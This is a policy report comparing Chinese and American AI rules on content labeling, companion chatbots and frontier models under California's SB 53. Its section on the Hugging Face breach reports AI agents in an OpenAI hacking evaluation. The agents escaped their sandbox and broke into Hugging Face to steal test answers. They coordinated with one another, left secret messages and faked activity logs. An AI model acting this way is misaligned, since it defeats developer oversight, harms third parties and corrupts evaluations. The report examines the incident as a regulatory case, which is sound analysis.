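Suppose a user in Chengdu asks an AI video service for a ten-second, 1,080-by-1,920-pixel clip of a flooded street. The service must show a notice such as "AI生成" (AI-generated) on the opening picture for at least two seconds, in characters at least 54 pixels high. It also writes a hidden label into the file's metadata that identifies the clip as AI-made, names the service and gives the clip a reference number. Any copy the user downloads must keep the visible notice.

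Article 9 allows the user to request a copy without the visible label if the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labeling. The service must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata should still identify the clip as AI-generated.

Article 10 requires the user to declare that the clip is AI-made when uploading it to a video platform. The platform must also check the file itself, and the notice it shows viewers depends on what it finds.

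| What the platform finds | Notice beside the video |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI content | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated |
| None of these | No notice |

In the first three cases, the platform adds a reference number and its own name or code to the metadata, so the file records both where it was made and where it was published.

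The system is much weaker against a user who wants viewers to believe the flood is real. Recording the clip from a screen creates a new file without the metadata, and editing can remove the notice. Article 10 forbids people to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so, but the platform may have only its detection software to identify the clip. If the software misses it, the clip appears without a notice, and viewers who are used to seeing labels on AI videos may trust it more.

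App stores have a smaller role. Article 7 requires them to ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, to check its labeling materials. Providers submit similar materials to CAC when they file a service.

### Enforcement in China

CAC started acting against unlabeled content before the measures took effect. In April 2025 it launched a campaign against the misuse of AI, and the first phase targeted missing labels, among other problems. By June it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items of content and acted against 3,700 accounts. These totals also cover offenses such as selling face-swapping tools, so they do not show how many cases involved missing labels.

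CAC began enforcing the new measures within three months. The first of its warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals came on November 25, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*). On February 12, 2026, it published a batch of cases about platforms that had carried AI content without labels (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases*).

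The best-known case involves ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. On April 28, 2026, CAC announced that three ByteDance products had not labeled AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character chat app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. It cited the Cybersecurity Law and the measures on generative AI and on labeling. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. Reuters noted that CAC gave no details of the penalties, so it is unclear whether anyone paid a fine.

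The case reaches step five even without a fine, because Chinese administrative law treats a warning as a formal penalty, though the lightest one. The reference to the Cybersecurity Law also matters because the labeling measures, like the measures on generative AI, contain no fines of their own.

Regulators then turned to the people who post the content. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports one round of enforcement. It is an early May entry in a database of AI incidents that relies on machine-written summaries of news. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures* records another round on July 10, under a May labeling policy for short videos.

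A broader campaign against irregularities in AI applications produced the largest totals. By September 2, 2026, regulators had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against 49,000 accounts and dealt with 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Most examples in CAC's notice have little to do with labels. They include fake disaster footage, crude remakes of classic novels and violent cartoons aimed at children. The notice mentions fines as one of the measures for AI services that hosted sexual content and refused to correct it.

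The rules are also spreading to particular kinds of content. From September 1, 2026, makers of micro-dramas (serials with very short episodes) must put a notice in a prominent place in every episode made with AI, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

### How well Chinese platforms comply

CAC's removal figures do not measure what share of AI content carries a label. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips were made in 2025, fourteen times as many as in 2024. If 1 percent lacked labels, that would be more than 20 million clips, over three times the number of items removed in the 2026 campaign.

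The ByteDance case is better evidence. ByteDance makes some of China's most popular AI tools and has plenty of engineers, yet three of its products were still breaking the rules almost eight months after they took effect. Smaller developers probably do worse. In its September notice, CAC credited four large chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao, with strengthening their labeling, but it included no test results.

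Ordinary users have reasons to avoid labels too. In *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a local legislator, Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) described a joint effort against people who use AI to fake evidence for refund claims. Someone who sends a seller a fake photograph of spoiled fruit will not declare it as AI-made. The regulator lists the labeling rules among its answers, but also relies on police work and software that looks for suspicious claims.

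### Federal guidance and the Take It Down Act

The main federal document on labeling is a technical overview (AI 100-4) that NIST published in November 2024. It compares hidden watermarks, metadata and detection software, and finds that no single method is enough. President Biden ordered the work in Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The overview remains useful to engineers, but it imposes no requirements and is at step two.

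The deepfake items in America's AI Action Plan concern courts. The plan recommends that NIST consider turning its program for evaluating deepfake detectors into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark. It also recommends that the Justice Department encourage agencies that hold hearings to consider a proposed rule of evidence. Under that rule, once one side showed that a recording could well be an AI fake, the other side would have to prove it was probably genuine. These recommendations are still at the first step toward binding requirements, and even if agencies carried them all out, they would not add labels to the videos people watch on their phones.

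Congress went further on intimate deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removal requests. Platforms must remove an image and any copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, according to a notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, reprinted in Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026).

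This duty applies equally to real photographs, and a platform must remove a deepfake even if it carries a clear AI label. The duty therefore has little to do with telling people what AI made.

The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties. On May 20, 2026, a day after the deadline, Newsroom America carried the FTC's announcement of warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still encouraged the public to report platforms that miss the 48-hour limit. Unlike a formal warning in China, a warning letter carries no penalty, so on this evidence the platform duty is at step four. Federal prosecutors in Ohio reportedly won the first conviction under the criminal part in April 2026, which would put that part at step five.

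### California's AI Transparency Act

California has the closest American equivalent to China's measures. The legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942 and has since amended it twice. In 2025, AB 853 moved the Act's start date from January to August 2, 2026, and added duties for other companies. SB 1000 rewrote much of the Act on September 30, 2026, with immediate effect.

| Who must act | Main duty | Start |
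|---|---|---|
| Developers of generative AI systems open to the public in California | Put a hidden label in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that checks for it | August 2, 2026 (rewritten September 30) |
| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect origin data in files and show it to users | January 1, 2027 |
| Websites that host AI models for download | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the label | January 1, 2027 |
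| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Offer a hidden label on recordings from new devices | January 1, 2028 |

According to the final text on CalMatters' bill tracker, the hidden label must give the developer's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also record whether the system created or altered the content, and be extremely hard to remove. These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible. The labeling duty does not cover text, whereas China's measures do.

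SB 1000 extended the Act to small developers by removing the threshold of one million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that films, television and streaming services are no longer exempt, and that the exemption now covers only some video games.

SB 1000 also dropped SB 942's requirement that developers offer users the option of adding a visible label. State Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that everything without one is authentic. The Chinese system has this weakness, since viewers may assume a fake flood video is real if someone strips its label. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), a staff analysis, adds that screenshots and file compression can remove watermarks. People can also run a genuine photograph through an AI system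 so that it comes out marked as fake.

TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the end of what it called "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for a consumer to see where content came from. This objection is especially strong until January 2027, because until then nobody in California has to show the hidden label to viewers, and a person who doubts a video has to run it through the right company's checking tool.

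SB 1000 made developers less responsible for their business customers. Under the earlier text, a developer that learned a licensee had disabled the label had to revoke the license within 96 hours (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The developer now has 72 hours to either end the license or notify the licensee, which then has another 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, or fails to report back, the developer must tell the state attorney general. The developer does not have to look for violations.

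The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored the rule for a month would owe about $150,000 for one continuing violation. That is trivial for OpenAI or Google but serious for some of the small companies that SB 1000 brought under the law. The legislature also barred lawsuits over past conduct that the new text allows. The developers' duty is at step four, and there has been little time to enforce it.

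### Why the two countries differ

China's regulators could require labels under existing law. CAC had required them since 2023, and its standards committee, TC260, published a voluntary guide to marking AI content in August of that year. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* dates the draft of the labeling measures to September 2024. China's Standardization Law allows mandatory standards for matters such as public safety, national security and the basic needs of economic and social management, and labels meant to curb fraud and rumors fit easily within that scope.

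Labeling also suits a mandatory standard better than chatbot safety does. An inspector can measure the height of a caption or look for a metadata field in seconds, while a judgment about whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable depends on the questions and the tester. Hidden labels also work only if every company uses the same format. California leaves the choice of format to industry by requiring labels that work with "widely recognized industry standards".

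China's leaders also want labels because they help the state control information. Investigators can use reference numbers and stored logs to trace a clip to the person who made it. California's Act, by contrast, prohibits its checking tools from revealing personal information without that person's consent.

In the United States, a general federal labeling requirement would need an act of Congress and would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to ban or compel speech. According to the Assembly analysis, courts blocked two of California's three 2024 laws on election deepfakes. A federal judge found in 2025 that one violated free speech rights and that the other conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

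Laws against publishing intimate images without consent are the easiest to defend in court because the victim is identifiable, the harm is severe and the images contribute nothing to public debate. The highest courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont had already upheld such state laws. But civil liberties groups warned that the Act's 48-hour deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material without checking, since the Act does not punish false requests.

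Laws that do more than require publication are more vulnerable in court. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which alters photographs to make people appear undressed. Masnick, who runs the technology law blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for such apps or for Musk but considers the law so broad that it is "pretty clearly unconstitutional". California's hidden labels are probably safer, because they make developers record facts in a file without forcing anyone to display a message. They would still be at risk if Congress overrode state AI laws.

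## Companion chatbots and the protection of minors

Companion chatbots let a person talk for months or years with an AI character that plays a friend, a relative or a romantic partner. Users usually know without a label that the character is a machine, but some become attached anyway. Regulators in the United States and China worry about teenagers who come to depend on these characters, and about chatbots that respond badly when a user talks of suicide. New York, California and China all brought legal duties for these services into force between November 2025 and July 2026. The US federal government has so far gone no further than an inquiry and a request to Congress.

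### From a risk list to national measures

China already had rules limiting the hours minors may play video games and requiring mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The 2023 measures on generative AI included a vague call to combat addiction, but CAC never followed it up, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026).

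In September 2025, TC260 listed addiction to human-like AI products as a risk in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. CAC published draft rules on December 27, 2025, and issued the final text with four other agencies on April 10, 2026. The rules, whose title Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates as Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, took effect on July 15.

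The Chinese government sees benefits in companion chatbots but worries about the risks to some users. A CAC official quoted in Beijing News' *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) praised the use of companion services in caring for small children and the elderly, but listed harm to minors and threats to life among the dangers. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people.

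### What the Chinese measures require

The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to offer "sustained emotional interaction". Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they also offer this kind of interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

- **Minors.** Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual relative, a virtual partner or any other virtual intimate relationship. Other companion services need a parent's consent if the child is under 14. Providers must identify minors and move them to a minors' mode, where parents can block characters and limit spending.
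- **Crises.** If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly threatens suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- **Dependence.** A reminder must appear after every two hours of continuous use. Providers may not make dependence a goal of the service, and the chatbot may not keep talking to stop a user from leaving.
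- **Assessment.** Providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office when they launch, and again when they reach one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for it.

Unlike the measures on generative AI and on labeling, these measures set their own fines. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and one whose violation harms someone's life or health can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. These fines are small for a successful company. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) reports that MiniMax, the Shanghai developer of the companion apps Xingye and Talkie, earned $18.75 million from them in the first nine months of 2025. The measures also allow an order to stop the service, which would cost such a company far more.

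Until then, Chinese law had concentrated on data and content. Chen Zihan (陈姿含), a legal commentator, argues in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) that the measures extend the law to relationships, because individually lawful messages can add up to emotional manipulation. A filter that checks each answer separately would miss such manipulation.

### What changed after the draft

CAC loosened the provisions that were expensive for companies and tightened those on children. The first four rows below draw partly on AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

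| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any human-like service that interacts emotionally | Only "sustained" emotional interaction, with everyday tools exempt |
| User raises suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | Provider gives help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's permission | Virtual partners and relatives banned |
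| Minors' mode | One mode | Settings for different age groups |
| Training models on users' chats | Separate consent for all of it | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Elderly users | Chatbot may not imitate their relatives | No such ban, but warnings and guidance |

Singer and Sheehan had predicted in February that CAC would weaken the consent rule, since almost all the companies train on users' conversations.

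Neither version says exactly when an ordinary chat becomes emotional interaction. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed that the rules apply when a conversation meets at least two of three criteria: the system actively recognizes emotions, the result changes its answers, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. TC260 has called for submissions for a standard to accompany the measures. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, considers the vague thresholds the hardest part of implementing the measures. Without numerical thresholds, a company cannot tell when a user's distress obliges it to intervene.

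### The first months

The largest platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, chose to leave the market and by July 15 had closed the features that let users chat with custom characters. Zhang Linghan told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, in *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), that the platforms could not check every user-made character for emotional companionship, so they removed access to the features as a precaution. Many users moved to specialized companion apps, some of which bought advertising to attract them. The measures may therefore have moved people from companies with large compliance departments to companies without them.

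Those apps were not ready for the measures. Southern Metropolis Daily tested ten of them on the eve of the measures for *AI拟人化新规前夜* (2026). All ten had a minors' mode, but only two verified age, and none fully blocked intimate role play with a tester posing as a child. Several characters refused when the tester directly asked them to become a partner, but agreed after the tester wrote a change of plot into the chat. The single-question tests used for filing would not reveal this weakness.

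Some apps quickly added limits for minors. According to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026), Zhumengdao limited minors to 40 minutes a day and 200 yuan of spending a month, and Xingye locked them out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. But these two apps and ByteDance's Maoxiang still let new users start without proving their age. The article also describes AI labels in gray type so faint that they blended into the background.

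Local officials had put pressure on companies before the measures took effect. In May, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had the app EchoMe withdrawn from stores after press reports, and Shanghai's CAC office has taken down 14,000 AI characters. Neither case is clearly a penalty under the new measures, so the duties in the measures are at step four of the scale for now. CAC's list of new filings for September and October 2026 included only one companion service, while the newspaper tested ten apps, though some of those may run on models that their developers filed earlier.

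### American lawsuits and state laws

In the United States, parents went to court before legislators acted. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to an AI character that encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A federal judge let the case proceed in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled early in 2026, so no court decided whether the companies were liable. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old filed a similar suit against OpenAI. Another case concerns an adult, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions.

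New York included rules on AI companions in its 2025 budget legislation, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025. The table compares their main terms with China's.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | July 15, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| Reminder during long use | Every two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for users known to be minors | Every three hours, for everyone |
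| User talks of suicide | Help, and a call to a guardian or emergency contact | Referral to crisis services under a published protocol | Referral to crisis services under a protocol |
| Virtual partners for minors | Banned | Allowed, with measures against sexually explicit content | No separate rule |
| Enforcer | CAC and other agencies | Injured users, through the courts | State attorney general |
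| Right to sue | None in the measures | Yes | No |
| Money at stake | Up to 200,000 yuan | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day |

Two days of violations in New York can bring a penalty as large as China's highest fine. California's penalty depends on someone being injured and suing, so it is more useful to a grieving family than to a teenager whose only problem is spending too many hours online. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals and prescriptive rules for larger threats, but note that nobody has tested either model at scale. The state duties, like China's, are at step four.

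In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so the companies must answer but do not have to change their products. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan bill that would ban AI companions for minors, as China has done. In its National Policy Framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to protect children, which puts the federal commitment at step one.

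### Why the rules came quickly

China and California took about the same time to get from the first official text on the subject to a binding requirement. TC260 named the risk in September 2025, and the duty began ten months later. A California state senator introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and it took effect eleven months later. China took three years if the 2023 call to combat addiction counts as the first mention. Regulators in both countries also knew about Garcia's lawsuit. Counting from that date, New York took just over a year, California 14 months and China almost 21 months.

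The publicized deaths probably set the timing of regulation, even in China, which had seen no case as prominent. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the Character.AI case. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026), Jia Weiheng (贾维恒) and Long Jiwei (龙继伟), lawyers at Han Kun, cite media reports of extreme incidents as one reason regulation sped up. Xin Yanyan (辛艳艳) and colleagues at Fudan University begin their study of American policy on AI companions, *我们还是理性人吗？* (2026), with the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI.

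Concern about child safety explains the content of the Chinese measures better than concern about deaths. If suicides had been CAC's main concern, it would have defended the crisis provisions most firmly. Instead it dropped the human takeover requirement and replaced guardian consent for minors with a ban. Focusing on child safety also let CAC reuse tools from video game regulation.

Industry resistance decided which provisions survived. Chinese companies had reasons to oppose the rules on training data and human takeover, and both became weaker, although CAC also had its own interest in keeping the industry competitive. The companies had less reason to oppose protection for minors. Two months before CAC published its draft, ByteDance's Douyin, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax had helped draft the Cyber Security Association of China's *向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), a voluntary guideline on generative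 AI for minors.

On the day Governor Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors and that technology companies had opposed. SB 243's reminders and referrals cost a company little, while AB 1064's ban could have reached general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Shared concern for children therefore explains most of the Chinese outcome, but it explains less of the American one than the low cost of the duties does. Deaths and concern for child safety were not enough to produce a federal duty in the United States because Congress has to agree on a text, whereas China's CAC needed only the agreement of its partner agencies.

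### Privacy and age checks

Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, objected to the draft's human takeover, warning that a stranger appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. CAC removed the takeover, but the duty to call a guardian raises a similar problem for a teenager whose distress comes from home. The duty applies only when a user's life, health or property is "clearly" in serious danger, but that word leaves room for judgment, and a company that fears punishment has an incentive to call too often.

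Age checks also require personal information. The app MoMood asks adults for a name, an identity number and the telephone number of an emergency contact. Leaking these details together with a record of intimate conversations would be very damaging. The measures require encryption, let users delete their chats and ban sharing them with third parties without consent. Apps can instead infer age from the conversation. Maoxiang showed one user a warning about minors after the user mentioned being 170 centimeters tall, but the user could close it.

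Children also get around identity checks, for instance by using a parent's details. Beijing News' *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) describes a girl in her last year of middle school who, a month after the measures took effect, had three adult accounts and one minor's account on a companion app. Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, says a few people will always get around identity checks and suggests occasional face scans for suspicious accounts. The scans would catch more children but also collect still more sensitive data, including from adults.

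California avoids much of this by applying its strictest duties only to users the company knows are minors. Adults do not have to show identification, but a company that never asks for a user's age has fewer duties.

Age may also be too narrow a test of who needs protection. Dong Huijuan (董慧娟) and Wang Bin (汪彬) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the Chinese measures should also consider users' mental state. That could help adults like the man in Connecticut, but providers would have to judge each user's mental health, most likely from private chats.

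## Frontier AI laws in US states and local AI rules in China

The companion chatbot laws followed deaths and lawsuits. State legislators have also acted on dangers that had caused little visible harm when the legislators began work, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Chinese cities passed AI regulations earlier, in 2022, but mainly to attract the industry.

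### How company promises became SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing safety policies for their most capable models in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to do the same. These policies typically list the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests for those abilities, and the safeguards the company would add if it found them. No public body could enforce the policies.

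State Senator Scott Wiener first tried to go further than these policies with SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Newsom vetoed it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

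Newsom then convened a group of researchers, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government would check the disclosures. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), Scott Wiener announced that a smaller bill, SB 53, would follow this approach. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

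Late amendments weakened the bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another amendment took risk assessments of models that companies use only internally out of the public reports, and the state now receives confidential summaries of them instead.

### Who must comply and with what

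The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. If a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 4 × 10^25 on later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies, though neither stage crosses the threshold alone. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

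| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Models used internally | None | Send the state a summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
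| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; tell staff their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework covers "catastrophic risk", defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The developer must explain how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages the risks of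 internal use.

The act does not specify where any threshold should lie or which safeguards are good enough. A California Assembly analysis of the bill confirmed that it prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. The main constraint on what a company writes is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

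The act's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a very powerful model must publish a basic report and notify the state of incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do either. These duties are therefore not binding requirements in this reference's sense, although employees can sue over retaliation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the highest fine for one violation equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

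SB 53 goes further than the Chinese filing system in one respect, because it also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a cover-up has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. If a covered employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

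### The Hugging Face breach

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Agents built on the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to their test. KQED reports that the agents took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 of them joined the attack.

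The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The act counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, and three of them require actual harm. Copying a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone would not trigger the duty to report.

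The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke that behavior. KQED reads the exception as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read it more narrowly because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not plan for an attack on a real company. The exception's wording supports their reading. They thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would be hardest to meet, since nobody was injured and the losses were small.

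They were writing in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, which, according to Mission Local, found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive than it was when Snow testified, although the dispute over catastrophic risk remains.

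A report would have given the state little information, since it needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The public would not have seen it, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The first public totals, without company names, are due from January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any company has reported an incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

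Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach, and in February his office was already hiring for an AI oversight program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Bonta had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December, so the large developers' duties remain at step four of the scale.

### Who writes the standard

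Companies have published the documents that SB 53 requires. Anthropic issued its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In its framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6, an earlier preview of that model, or GPT-6 Astra, and had instead assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices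 fit regulatory requirements.

OpenAI's defense is weakest on loss of control. The act requires developers to summarize the assessments they carry out under their published frameworks, and according to the Midas Project, OpenAI's older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" AI companies "to choose what the rules are". A company can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less. If it weakens its framework, California's SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on news reports,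 tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

Supporters reply that legislators do not yet know enough to write good technical rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in ineffective methods while late ones leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to use companies' existing expertise to produce evidence for better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

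The OpenAI dispute partly supports this reply. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's releases with its promises only because the company had published those promises, and the attorney general can now sue over a gap that would once only have embarrassed the company. But the state's means of checking compliance are weak. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigators to an 18-day period and had them agree not to examine how well its safeguards worked, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. An auditor with legal powers would not have needed to accept those terms.

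Opinion in Sacramento has shifted since the breach. OpenAI asked for a tougher version of SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of state-approved verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

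Newsom also signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, seeking advice on compulsory verification, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations, which came in November. Under them, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and it would require independent testing from training to deployment and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

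The recommendations would bring back the requirements for outside audits and shutdown capability that Newsom vetoed in 2024. They are at step one of the scale. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028 unless it passed as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote.

### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the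 law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

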